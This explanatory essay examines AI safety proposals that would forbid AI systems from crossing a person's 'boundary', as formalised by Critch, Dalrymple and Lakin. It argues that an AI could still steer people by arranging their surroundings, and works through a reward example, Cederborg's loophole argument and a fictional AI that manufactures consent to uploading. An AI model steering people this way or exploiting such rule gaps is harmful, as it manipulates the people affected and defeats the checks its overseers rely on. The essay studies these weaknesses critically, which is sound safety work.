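# Controlling a person's surroundings without crossing their boundary

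## What a personal boundary is, and what it leaves outside

In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, a person's boundary is the layer that separates their thoughts and body from the rest of the world. Several researchers want a rule that forbids a far more capable AI from crossing it. Such a rule clearly covers an AI that drugs someone or tampers with their brain, but it is much less clear whether it covers an AI that arranges everything around a person without touching their body or mind.

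Suppose a woman, Nora, moves to a new city, and someone there takes charge of her surroundings. They decide what the shops on her street sell and which products sit at eye level. They choose which posts appear in her feed, which job offers reach her and who sits at the next table in the café. They never touch her, threaten her or tell her anything false. After two years Nora has the job, the friends and the habits that this person wanted her to have, and she chose every one of them herself. The controller is whoever arranges the surroundings, whether a human, an institution or an AI. Steering from outside means bringing about a chosen behaviour by arranging the surroundings, without crossing the boundary.

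### Why a boundary and not a list of preferences

The more familiar proposal, telling an AI what people want and having it act on that, has three problems: people disagree about what they want, they change their minds, and a capable enough AI could change their minds for them. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) has said his favourite goal for a powerful AI is defending existing beings' boundaries. In a comment that Chris Lakin reproduces in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he called this goal "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic as 'human values'".

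The researcher Andrew Critch has worked out the mathematics of boundaries. Critch's examples are a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a computer network and a national border. The idea is attractive because an outsider can find each of these without asking anyone what they value. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines a boundary by where information flows, so that observers with very different values could agree on where it lies and whether something has crossed it. Critch suspects that very different kinds of living system would tend to adopt respect for boundaries as a norm, but calls this speculation. In *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone*, Lakin prefers the word "membrane" because a membrane lets some things through and stops others.

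Behavioural economics gives another reason to distrust preferences as a foundation. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) describes a school cafeteria director who discovers that what the children eat depends on the order of the dishes. The dishes have to be in some order, so there may be no choice the children would have made on their own for a neutral arrangement to match. An AI told to satisfy preferences would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because its own arrangements would help form the preferences, whereas a person's boundary would not shift with those arrangements.

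### Critch's model

Critch starts from the complete state of the world at one moment and assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. Critch then divides the world into four parts that don't overlap. V is the inner state, which Critch calls the "viscera". Nora's includes her memories, moods and blood chemistry. P is the perception side of the boundary, the part that the world mainly controls, such as the pattern of light on her retinas. A is the action side, the part that she mainly controls, such as her speech and hand movements. E is the environment, which is everything else.

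Influence is supposed to run in a loop. The environment (E) acts on P, P acts on V, V acts on A, and A acts on E. The model leaves out any direct effect of E on V or A, and any direct effect of V on E or P. Giving Nora an injection while she sleeps would be E acting directly on V. A stranger grabbing her wrist and making her sign a contract would be E acting directly on A. Reading her thoughts from a brain scan would be V acting on E without going through anything she says or does.

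Statisticians call a layer like A and P together a Markov blanket. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, learning more about one side, inside or outside, no longer helps to predict the other. Critch's full name for a boundary is an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because separate channels carry influence inward and outward, and approximate because no real blanket is perfect.

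To put a number on the imperfection, Critch uses mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, commonly in bits. Yesterday's weather has some mutual information with today's; a fair coin has none. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for an observer who already knows certain facts: given those, how much does the new fact add? Infiltration, the leak from outside to inside, is then

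Infil = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Here I stands for mutual information, the facts after the vertical bar are those the observer already has, and Agg combines the results for all time steps. The formula measures how much better an observer who knows Nora's present inner state, actions and perceptions could predict her next inner state and next actions by also looking at the rest of the world.

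Suppose a device flips a fair coin at each step and, through an implant, jerks Nora's arm left on heads and right on tails. Her thoughts, posture and senses don't help predict which way the arm will move, but the coin determines it, so infiltration is one bit per step. If the coin instead determines which of two words lights up on a screen in front of her, infiltration is zero. The word reaches her mind through P, so an observer who already knows what is on her retinas gains nothing from knowing how the coin landed.

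This formula is closely related to directed information, a standard measure in information theory. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) defines directed information as the sum over time of how much one sequence reveals about the next value of another, given the second sequence's past. By that measure, the word on the screen would count as information flowing into Nora. Critch also treats P as known, so whatever comes in through the senses drops out of the sum. The exclusion is deliberate, since a person who took in nothing would be blind and deaf, but it also means that the measure does not capture who filled the senses or why.

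Exfiltration is the same idea in the other direction:

Exfil = Aggₜ I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

It measures how much knowing Nora's current inner state would help predict what happens next in the world, beyond what her actions already reveal. Mind-reading increases it. The boundary is perfect if both quantities are zero.

Nobody has a perfect boundary. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, points out that people breathe in viruses and that their brain waves spread into the space around the head, and adds that people work to limit such leakage. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats separation as a number between 0 and 1 that varies from place to place. Any rule against crossing therefore needs a threshold. It also matters how the rule combines time steps. Critch allows an average or a maximum, and one catastrophic second would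 barely change the average over a lifetime but would determine the maximum.

A boundary can be crossed without being violated. Critch describes two single-celled organisms that open up to each other to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but each cell opens through its own decision-making process, so Critch considers this a crossing rather than a violation. Lakin's simpler version equates violation with infiltration, so it would need a clause about consent to exclude this case.

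One weakness of the model is that its infiltration figure depends on which possible histories of the world it is given. If the environment never varies in any of them, infiltration is zero even if wires run into Nora's head, because a constant carries no information. Scott Garrabrant, whose own theory of agents resembles Critch's, admired the post but doubted that a boundary splits neatly into an action side and a perception side, since some parts may seem to be controlled by both the person and the world, or by neither. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. One could use this method, for example, on a phone that finishes Nora's sentences for her.

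### What the controller can arrange

Critch describes a living system with two rules. The decision rule takes Nora's V, A and P and gives the odds of her next thoughts and actions. It can describe her perfectly only if infiltration is zero, and in that sense a person with an intact boundary makes her own decisions. The situation rule takes A, P and E and gives the odds of what the world does next and what she perceives next. Most of Critch's post concerns the decision rule. The post covers the surroundings mainly through the requirement that they be "sufficiently hospitable", meaning that they must not destroy the conditions the organism needs to go on living and deciding.

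Nora's controller works on the situation rule, deciding what she will come across and what will follow from each thing she does. This requires no infiltration, and her decision rule can stay as it is. Vladimir Nesov raised a related objection in a comment on Lakin's post, arguing that a guarantee against hidden side channels is not much help if an attacker can still take over through the known ones. That seems right as far as it goes, though "take over" is a strong term for milder kinds of control, such as a shopkeeper arranging a shelf.

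Computer scientists often model choice over time as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in some state picks one of the available actions, receives a reward and moves to a new state. This model is convenient for sorting what a controller can change.

The controller can set rewards. For example, Nora's employer pays extra for weekend shifts, or an app gives her points for opening it daily. Her options stay the same, but the rewards for choosing them change.

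The controller can also curate options, so that Nora picks freely from a set that someone else selected. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz note that a restaurant's chef has decided what there is to eat before anyone designs the menu. A diner can compare only the dishes on the menu, and she may not notice that others are missing.

Staging situations means deciding which state comes next, such as whom Nora meets, what she happens to see, or whether the job offer arrives before or after her rent goes up. In *Learning to Design Games* (2017), the environment learns to pick the next state, given the agent's current state and action. The paper's suggested uses include game levels that suit a player's stage of learning, traffic signals, and shop layouts that encourage impulse purchases and long stays.

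Setting defaults and the order of options fits the model least well, because a perfectly rational agent would pay almost no attention to either. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz give the example of Washington State, where drivers renewing their licence plates could once choose to add a $5 fee for state parks. The state then began charging everyone who did not opt out, though the fee and the options stayed the same. Controllers can rarely avoid setting a default, because something has to happen when a person does nothing, but they can sometimes refuse to proceed until the person chooses.

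Engineers study this kind of influence as environment design. Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009), in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, consider an interested party who wants to influence an agent's decisions through limited changes to its environment, including cases where the party only partly knows how the agent decides. *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* considers human decision makers, who likewise choose after the party has changed the environment. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats acting on the agent itself as a separate technique, but notes that changing one agent also changes the environment the others experience. Nora's friends are part of her surroundings, so a controller who talks them into moving away has changed her situation without speaking to her.

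The subject excludes force, threats of force, and direct persuasion, which means addressing Nora with arguments, pleas or lies meant to change her mind. It also excludes simple deprivation, which takes something away without aiming to produce any particular behaviour. A commenter on Lakin's compilation imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, although the AI never crosses anyone's boundary. This is a serious objection to treating boundaries as the whole of safety, but the example falls outside the subject because the AI isn't steering anyone. These distinctions are not sharp. A curated feed of other people's arguments is a form of persuasion, and a menu with one dish looks a lot like deprivation.

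The best-known terms for arranging people's surroundings come from Thaler and Sunstein. Choice architecture is how options are ordered, described and preset for a chooser, and how much effort each one takes. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid", as quoted in *What Is a Nudge?*. Putting fruit at eye level is therefore a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban forbids an option.

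The definition of a nudge is narrower than everyday use of the word suggests. In *Rethinking nudge*, Mongin and Cozic (2018) take the condition about options to mean that a nudge may add options but not remove any. They find the condition about incentives harder to pin down, because if "economic" covers only prices and incomes, electroshock therapy would satisfy it. Even so, large rewards fail that condition, and removing options fails the other. Much of what Nora's controller does is therefore not nudging, so the usual defence of nudges, that people can easily opt out, does not automatically apply to it.

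## How a person can be steered while their boundary stays intact

Some supporters of boundaries hope that they would protect people from manipulation as well as injury. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), a post proposing that safety is largely a matter of keeping boundaries intact, suggests that people are not being manipulated if nobody violates their mental boundary. It also asks for ways to make someone unsafe without piercing their boundary, and readers supplied several. Steering a person from outside is one such way, and a small calculation shows that it can be strong while both of Critch's measures stay at zero.

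### Two buttons

In this invented example, Nora has an app with two buttons, left and right. In each round she presses one, and the app shows her either a gold star or nothing. After a star, she presses the same button again with probability 0.9. After no star, she switches with probability 0.8. These probabilities are the same for both buttons.

If the app hands out stars by tossing a coin, Nora presses each button half the time. Her chance of switching is then 0.45 (half of 0.1 plus half of 0.8), whichever button she pressed last.

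Now suppose a controller wants her to press left, and so gives a star for every left press and none for a right press. When Nora is on left, she moves to right with probability 0.1. When she is on right, she moves to left with probability 0.8. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, so if L is the share of left presses,

0.1 × L = 0.8 × (1 − L)

L = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89

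The controller has raised the share of rounds in which Nora presses left from 50% to 89%, and the change happens quickly. If she starts on right, her chance of pressing left is 80% in the next round and 88% in the one after. She also gets a star in 89% of rounds instead of 50%, so she might well say that the app has improved.

To apply Critch's measures, let each round take two time steps, one for Nora's press and one for the app's response. Her last press is part of A, the action side of her boundary. The star, or its absence, is part of P, the perception side. The controller's plan is part of the environment, E. Infiltration here measures how much better an observer who already knows Nora's inner state, her last press and what is on her screen could predict her next press by also looking at the controller's plan. It is zero because her next press depends only on her last press, the star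 and some randomness of her own.

Exfiltration is also zero, because the app responds only to the button she pressed. Anyone who knows that button and the plan can predict the star, and knowing her thoughts as well would not improve the prediction.

There is a catch, which is that this plan never changes, and infiltration is always zero when the environment doesn't vary. To make the test fairer, let the controller toss a fair coin at the start to decide which button to favour. Infiltration is still zero, for the same reason as before, but Nora's presses now reveal something about the coin. Once she has settled down, each press matches the favoured side with probability 8/9. An observer who has seen no presses is one full bit uncertain about the coin. After seeing one press, the observer's remaining uncertainty is

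−(8/9) log₂(8/9) − (1/9) log₂(1/9) ≈ 0.50 bits

Each choice therefore carries about half a bit of information about the controller's plan, and infiltration measures none of it. These half-bits overlap because they all concern the same coin toss, so they total at most one bit over the whole game. A controller who tossed again every fifty rounds would pass new information to the person's choices with each toss.

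### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the person being very predictable and the controller setting every reward. If Nora repeated a starred choice with probability 0.6 and switched after an unstarred one with probability 0.5, the same controller would get her to press left only 56% of the time. If stars made no difference to her, she would press left 50% of the time.

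If the controller sets only a fraction f of the stars and the rest are random, Nora's share of left presses is about 0.5 + 0.39f. Control over half the stars gives 69%, and control over a tenth gives 54%. Ordinary life is probably closer to the tenth, since people also get rewards from employers, friends, shops and the weather. An increase of four percentage points would hardly matter to Nora, but among a million people with the same habits it would add about 39,000 left presses in every round.

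Defiance would not help Nora much. Suppose she reversed her current habits, switching after a star with probability 0.9 and staying put after no star with probability 0.8. The controller could then get her to press left 82% of the time by giving stars only for right. Caring less about the stars would protect her, and so would acting on something the controller can't see. If her choices also depended on private moods, for example, a controller who couldn't read them would do worse. A rule against exfiltration therefore gives some protection against steering, although a patient observer can learn a lot about someone's moods from what they do.

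Nora's choice also differs from most important decisions because she faces it again and again and gets an immediate response. People choose a career or a spouse only a few times. Experiments can test whether real people respond to rewards this strongly even in simple repeated choices, and researchers have run some in which they tuned the rewards to steer people.

### Why infiltration misses the stars

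The controller influences Nora only through the star on her screen, and infiltration excludes anything that comes in through the senses. Infiltration is also measured one step at a time, and a single star is an ordinary event, like a smile from a shopkeeper. The controller steers Nora through the rule that connects stars to presses, which infiltration does not capture because it takes each star as given.

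Nora's two habits are a decision rule in the sense of *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, and they describe her perfectly in every round. The controller never changes them and has no reason to, because the scheme relies on them.

A comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raises a similar difficulty. Cells generally let viruses in through their membranes, just as they let in nutrients. The commenter could not explain why the virus violates the boundary and the nutrient doesn't without mentioning what the cell prefers, yet one of the main attractions of boundaries was that they avoided talk of preferences. Likewise, a star meant to steer Nora and a star meant as sincere feedback both reach her through her eyes and look identical.

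### Measuring by intervention

Critch draws the model as a causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for the mathematics of cause and effect. But the measure of infiltration comes from a probability distribution over histories of the world, so it reflects which things tend to occur together. One could instead define a boundary by interventions, which means changing one thing by hand, leaving the rest alone, and seeing what follows.

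The app shows why this might be better. Suppose the controller also gives Nora an implant that reads the plan and pushes her finger towards the favoured button, which is plainly a crossing. Anyone who knows her last press and whether it earned a star can already work out which button the controller favours. If she pressed left and got a star, or pressed right and got none, the favoured button is left. Seeing the plan adds no information, so infiltration is still zero as long as the implant adds no randomness of its own, even though it is moving her finger. An intervention would expose the implant, because switching the plan from left to right while keeping her last press and the star the same would change the odds of her next press.

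Critch could reply that a realistic set of histories would include some in which the app misfires. Her last press and the star would then no longer fully reveal the plan, and the implant would register as infiltration. This would work, but the result would depend on someone's choice of which misfires to include and how likely to make them. It seems less arbitrary to start from the mechanisms that exist and ask what would happen if each of them changed. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* reports a separate doubt about the definition that this would not resolve, which is that Markov blankets are poor at following things that move through space.

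If the implant is removed and the test is repeated with Nora's last press and the star held fixed, switching the plan has no effect on her next press. The intervention test therefore detects the implant but not the influence of the stars, which Critch's measure also does not detect. To detect that influence, the test must let the stars change along with the plan and include the effect that passes through Nora's senses. Switching the plan from left to right then cuts her left presses from 89% to 11%.

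A test of this kind catches almost everything. If Nora reads a new bus timetable and leaves home at a different time, the timetable has influenced her through her senses, but nobody would call that a violation. Any measure that counts such influence needs a way to distinguish a timetable from a scheme to control her. The size of the effect isn't enough, because the timetable may well have the larger effect.

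Dalrymple already defines a violation in terms of intervention. Replying to a list of test cases under the same post, he wrote that an action pierces a boundary if it makes a certain simplified model of the person less accurate than it would otherwise have been. In that model, the world reaches the person only through the usual channels. Ordinary speech does not pierce the boundary, but a sound that causes physical damage does. Giving someone free food probably does not, if they have the usual control over whether to accept it. One test case is very close to steering. Someone offers you a bad trade, knowing that you will take it because of an advertisement you have just seen. Dalrymple answered that this was "Definitely not" a violation, because the person making the offer exploits a tendency without having corrupted it. Nora's controller exploits her habits in much the same way.

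Dalrymple was less sure about showing someone the advertisement, and called this "a weak point" of the concept. His test compares an influence with what people typically meet, so it would rule out an unprecedented superstimulus but allow a familiar kind of advertisement. He thinks the familiar kinds are already pretty bad. A controller who kept to ordinary commercial practice would therefore have a lot of room to steer people.

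### Holes that people cannot find

Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what goals a powerful AI should have, raises a different objection to boundaries in a comment on the post. Cederborg imagines an AI that wants to hurt a man called Steve without piercing his boundary. The AI creates minds that Steve would care about, makes them suffer, and never tells him. Nothing inside Steve changes, so there is no infiltration. The AI doesn't need to read his mind either, because someone who knew Steve beforehand can tell it which minds to create.

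Cederborg accepts that the designers could add a rule against this. But they can only add rules against attacks they think of, and a sufficiently clever AI will think of others. Cederborg compares adding such rules to keeping an AI in a box by sealing every exit that humans can find. Even if the designers knew they had sealed all of those exits, Steve would be little safer, because the AI could find more.

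This argument is convincing against a boundary whose designers fix one flaw at a time. It is less convincing against a mathematical proof, which can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has imagined. However, a proof covers only what the definition covers. A proof that infiltration is zero would not protect Steve, because infiltration is zero throughout Cederborg's example. Another commenter went further and suspected that every definition of a boundary either leaves easy ways to destroy the person or is so broad that people's boundaries constantly overlap. Someone reasonably replied that this was a claim about all possible definitions, made without an argument.

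Cederborg limits the claim to an AI that already wants to hurt Steve, and says boundaries may be useful against other dangers. Cederborg is particularly worried about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build an AI that does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Cederborg argues that a few fanatics who think heretics deserve eternal torture could come to dominate such an AI.

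The example of the suffering minds is about harm, not steering, since Steve behaves exactly as he would have anyway. But the argument about unfindable holes also applies to steering. If a rule forbids the controller to reward Nora with stars, the controller can still change the order of the buttons, the time at which the app opens, or which of her friends use it. A cleverer controller would have options that the rule's writers had never considered.

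Steering is in one respect easier to detect than secret cruelty to minds that Steve never hears about, which leaves no trace in his behaviour. Steering has to reach the person's senses and change their behaviour, so an investigator could in principle compare Nora with similar people whom nobody is steering.

Steering is harder to prevent in one respect, because it requires no ill will. Cederborg concludes that the AI must not want to hurt Steve, and proposes giving each person a say in which preferences about them an AI adopts. An AI that only wanted Nora to be healthy and employed would not want to hurt her, but it might still steer her all day.

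### Arranging for consent in fiction

*Friendship is Optimal*, a novella published online in late 2012 by a writer known as Iceman, describes an AI of roughly this kind. In TV Tropes' summary of the plot, a game studio builds an AI called Celest-A.I. to run an online game based on *My Little Pony* and satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI works out how to move people's minds permanently into the game, which destroys their bodies. It may not coerce anyone into this, and it needs a person's consent before it uploads them or alters their mind. It obeys the exact wording of these rules and arranges events so that people agree.

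The clearest case involves Lars, who works at the studio. After his upload he spends a miserable month as a pony. He then learns that the AI could have altered his mind to make him enjoy it, and that he would have refused if he had known this at the start. He complains that the AI should have set things up so that he would come to want the alteration. The AI stares at him, and he realises that the month was meant to do that. By this time Lars's mind runs on the AI's computers, so he no longer has much of a boundary in the ordinary sense. Still, the AI doesn't change his dislike of being a pony until he asks it to, and it gets him to ask by controlling what he experiences.

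The people who stay behind are another example. As more workers leave for the game, including those who do essential jobs, life outside gets worse, and Lars finds that his money buys less and less of what he wants. Each person who agrees to go makes it harder for the others to refuse. Other episodes are worse examples. Before the upload, Lars gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and the story hints that the AI has put alcohol directly into his blood, which a rule against crossing boundaries would forbid. The AI also talks a lonely student into uploading by playing on his failures at dating, which is direct persuasion.

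The rule in the story is about consent, and it fails in much the same way as a rule about boundaries would. The AI has to check whether a person agreed, but not how they ended up in a situation where they would agree. The story isn't evidence that a real AI could do the same. Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety, and gave the AI an inhuman knowledge of psychology as well as technology that nobody has. Even with these advantages, the AI never gets the last man on Earth to agree to upload, and he dies a human.

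## The view that an intact boundary is the right minimum

Critch, Dalrymple and Lakin all accept that bad things can happen to a person whose boundary is intact. They propose an intact boundary as the minimum protection everyone should have. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, Lakin calls this "bare minimum safety" and says that an intact membrane does not by itself cause anything good in the outside world. Steering would refute the claim that an intact boundary is all anyone needs, but it is less clearly an objection to the claim that everyone needs at least that.

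### Why start from boundaries

Critch (2022) argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences and therefore easier to point out to a machine. Different observers can often detect a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables", whereas they can infer a preference only from behaviour. Nora may eat at the same café every day because she loves the food or because she knows of nowhere else, and her behaviour looks the same either way. Critch expects boundaries to play a special role in bargains and social contracts because outsiders can observe them.

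This advantage shrinks in harder cases. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple, asks when a baby gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol you can give someone before crossing theirs. Counting bits would not answer any of these questions. Lakin also came to doubt that whether a membrane has been pierced is always objective, but still thought people could prevent piercing. Observers can probably agree on whether a knife or an implant crosses a boundary, though, and a minimum may not need much more than that.

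Boundaries also let people with different values live next to each other. The writer Joe Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose one oddity is that they spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal society doesn't need to approve of this to leave them alone, as long as they aren't hurting anyone. Carlsmith calls a wish to control what other people do in their own space a "meddling preference". An AI that maximised the world's total welfare would have such preferences about every backyard, while an AI that only protected boundaries would never have to decide whose hobbies were worthwhile. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has a settled ethics of boundaries, and is less hopeful than Critch that many kinds of agent would converge on one.

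The last attraction of this view is equality. Lakin's *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) collects Dalrymple's remarks about a "night-watchman singleton", an AI powerful enough to have no rivals that gives its citizens a baseline of security and does nothing else. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state. Each citizen has a score of zero if nobody has violated their boundary and they have basic access to natural resources, and a negative score otherwise. The AI tries to raise the lowest score, which is also the world's score. If a million people are at 0 and one person is at −5, the world's score is −5, and sacrificing that person to make the others more comfortable would not raise it.

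Taking the minimum is awkward because a thousand people at −5 give the same score as one, and an AI that can't help the person at −5 has no reason to help someone at −4. A controller who steered all million citizens, while keeping them supplied and crossing nobody's boundary, would still get a perfect score of zero.

### How much safety a floor could give

Dalrymple's case rests on a conjecture he calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). It concerns the histories that result when an AI's plans play out over a limited time in a detailed model of the world. He conjectures that there is a list of features of these histories that people can understand, each scored at zero or below. Under the hypothesis, humanity very probably survives if every feature stays near zero, and keeping them all there is feasible with technology within scientific reach.

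Dalrymple compares this to protecting someone's hearing. You don't need to understand music to know that their ears are safe if the sound stays below 80 decibels. The right list would include more than "don't kill everyone" but less than everything a wise humanity would want, and he finds it plausible that boundaries lie in that gap. The protection would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, because cancer grows inside the person's boundary.

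Nora's situation is not a counterexample to this hypothesis, since the steering hasn't killed her and doesn't threaten humanity. In the hearing comparison, the controller is like a shop that plays quiet music to keep customers from leaving, and the volume limit still protects their ears. Dalrymple was also thinking of a short period, and was optimistic about finding prohibitions that would work for a few weeks until someone had a better solution. A few weeks of steering would matter much less than a lifetime of it.

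The more serious problem is that steering could remove even this minimum protection. Any workable rule has to let people open their own boundaries. Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, which an overzealous protector would otherwise prevent. He thinks Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", procedures by which people can consent to a crossing, would be strictly better than his own version if it worked, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics. Once consent can open a boundary, a controller who can arrange for consent can get through it. Similarly, a controller who can arrange the result of a vote on whether to keep the night watchman can get rid of it.

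Critch gives a partial answer in a passage about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Critch requires the AI not to interfere too much with a person's thinking about whether to correct it, and lists meddling with their perceptions, as well as their thoughts and actions, as interference. This goes further than a ban on infiltration, because it could cover information that arrives normally through the eyes. But it protects only decisions about correcting the AI, and "too much" is not yet defined. Extending the protection to consent would be a natural next step, and would require a way to tell when someone has improperly arranged a person's perceptions.

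### Dalrymple's test

Dalrymple's test compares two kinds of model of a person. The ordinary model has only the usual channels, while the second kind has the same parts but also lets influence cross the boundary in any way. An action pierces the boundary if the ordinary model predicts worse, relative to the best model of the second kind, than it would have without the action.

The implant jerks Nora's arm left or right according to a coin toss. The ordinary model predicts her movements from her thoughts and what she sees, so it can only give each direction a probability of one half. The second model can also include the coin's direct effect on her arm, so it is right every time. This gap in accuracy did not exist before the operation, so fitting the implant pierces her boundary. With the gold stars, the gap stays at zero for the same reason that infiltration does.

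This is close to Critch's measure. For inward influence, the average gap between the two models' errors equals infiltration if both models are as accurate as their structure allows and error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Dalrymple adds a comparison with what would have happened otherwise and an appeal to what is typical for people. Both additions matter in his answers to a reader's seven test cases.

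| What someone does | Does it pierce the boundary? | Dalrymple's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distracts you by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech uses the normal route through the senses |
| Destroys all your food sources | Almost surely not | Separate positive goals have to cover food and water |
| Withholds a cure while you are dying | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact on you |
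| Seals your house in concrete with you inside | Probably | People can normally walk to a nearby street, and now you can't |
| Gives you food you would have bought anyway | Probably not | You have the usual control over whether to accept it |
| Offers a bad trade, knowing an advertisement you just saw will make you accept | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency without having corrupted it |
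| Shows you the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect resembles that of typical human contact |

The concrete and food cases both involve something outside your skin, and either could kill you, but only the concrete counts as a violation. This is because the ordinary model of a person includes being able to walk down the street but apparently not having something to eat. So what the boundary covers depends on what the modeller considers a normal part of being a person. Dalrymple adds that pouring more concrete around someone who is already effectively imprisoned would not be a further violation. By the same reasoning, a controller who took over an arrangement that already confined Nora might do nothing wrong by this test.

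The withheld cure shows that the proposal contains two rules. A reader asked whether the answer would be the same if the disease was about to violate the person's boundary. The AI could let an epidemic spread under a rule that only forbids it to pierce boundaries, but not under the night watchman's score, which counts violations whoever or whatever causes them. Neither rule gives the AI a reason to stop someone else from steering Nora, because steering her doesn't violate her boundary by Dalrymple's test.

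For steering, the answers about the trade and the advertisement matter most. Under the trade answer, a controller can use the habits Nora already has, because exploiting them is "not a «boundary» violation" unless someone has "counterfactually corrupted" them. A controller might also spend a year teaching her to chase stars and then exploit that habit. The teaching would affect her tendencies, so it would be judged like the advertisement, by whether the method resembles what people typically meet. Parents, teachers and employers all shape habits with small rewards, so both stages would probably pass, even though the controller would have created the tendency and then exploited it.

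Dalrymple calls the advertisement case "a weak point", which seems too mild because what people typically encounter changes. If feeds designed to hold attention become part of ordinary life, a model fitted to ordinary life will predict their effects well, and the feeds will stop looking like violations. One could fix the standard at an earlier date, but someone would have to choose that date and defend it. That choice would be a judgement about which influences are good for people, and boundaries were supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

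In the dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple says he ultimately wants to formalise rules against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. People disagree about whether steering disrespects autonomy. If it does, his test doesn't cover everything he wanted it to.

### Whether the patches reach steering

Dalrymple meant the test to be used alongside a handful of positive goals, such as providing clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere fit to live in. These goals address the destroyed food sources but don't help Nora, who has plenty to eat.

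His second patch would ban autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people. Before such a system acted, supervisory AIs of roughly human ability, isolated from the outside world, would reject any proposed action they could read as a message with real content. This would stop an AI from arguing with Nora or flattering her. It might also stop the stars, if the supervisors took a star to mean "well done". But moving the products on a shelf isn't a message in any ordinary sense, and neither is delaying a job offer until after her rent goes up or deciding who sits at the next table in the café. The supervisors could treat every arrangement as a hint, but then they would have to reject nearly everything the system did where people could see it.

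A reader doubted that anyone would adopt the ban, because companies and countries were already using such systems against each other and advertisers had every incentive to continue. Dalrymple also mentions a criterion for deception proposed by the writer Mariven. It requires a model of what people believe about the world, and he admits such a model is not a fully accurate picture of the mind. In any case, Nora's controller has not told her anything false.

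Critch's post contains an idea that would do more to prevent steering without messages, although Critch presents it for a different purpose. Critch describes an electrician whose goal is working electrics and whose scope limits what the electrician may touch or even think about in reaching that goal. The electrician may not sneak in and unplug the living-room heater, even if that would prevent electrical faults. An AI with such a scope could keep the shelves on Nora's street full but couldn't use them to influence whom she befriends. But many people would want to buy an AI whose scope was to change behaviour. If a shop hired an AI to increase sales, steering customers would be part of its job.

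### Whether people can resist, and whether they should

Lakin answers worries about manipulation differently, arguing that people can defend themselves. In Lakin's view, stabbing someone is fundamentally different from showing them propaganda, because they can resist the propaganda. Lakin makes an exception for someone who could control a person by scanning their brain, simulating it forward in time and working backwards from the desired behaviour. In the dialogue, Lakin says that the person would then no longer be sovereign from the scanner's point of view, and the idea of a boundary would no longer hold. Short of that, Lakin thinks manipulating a person against their resistance is like breaking a good cipher, possible in theory but not in practice.

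This view is partly right. People ignore most of the advertisements they see, and theories that treat them as puppets tend to overpredict how much they are influenced. The view also gives people a reason to become harder to distract or fool, as Lakin advises for everyday annoyances.

But the comparison with a cipher is poor, because a good cipher gives away almost nothing to someone without the key, while people reveal a great deal about themselves by what they do. The controller in the two-button game needed to know only two of Nora's habits, could have learned both by watching her play, and succeeded by determining just 89% of her presses. People also have to notice an influence before they can resist it. Nora can recognise a leaflet as propaganda and throw it away, but she can't object to losing a job offer she never knew about. Lakin's claim is plausible for messages that people can see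 and evaluate, but much weaker for arrangements they can't.

Critch's argument about openness is harder to answer, because it makes complete resistance look undesirable. Critch writes that letting someone else change your preferences is "a profound kind of vulnerability" and a way of opening a boundary. There are good rules for changing beliefs, such as Bayes' theorem for updating probabilities on new evidence, but nobody has an equivalent for preferences. People pick up preferences from those around them, and Critch suspects that this is a large part of what holds societies together, because people who want similar things cooperate more easily.

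Cells in an embryo open small channels to their neighbours and exchange signals through them, which lets them build a body that no single cell could plan. Critch cites the biologist Michael Levin's work on these channels, and hopes that an abstract account of when cells open and close them would also help explain when people should let others influence what they want. On this view, the plasticity of preferences is "a feature, rather than a bug".

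If Critch is right, a minimum that shut out every outside influence on people's wants would damage them. That favours a modest boundary over an ambitious one. But the same influence also offers a very effective way to steer people. If Nora tends to want what the people near her want, then whoever chooses those people can affect what she wants, even if each of them is sincere. Cells in an embryo don't have a third party choosing their neighbours. Critch asks when a person should open up to others, but doesn't discuss who should decide which people are around them. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Critch knows of no satisfying study of the saying that you are the average of the people closest to you, and thinks the saying is probably wrong in important ways.

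### What became of the programme

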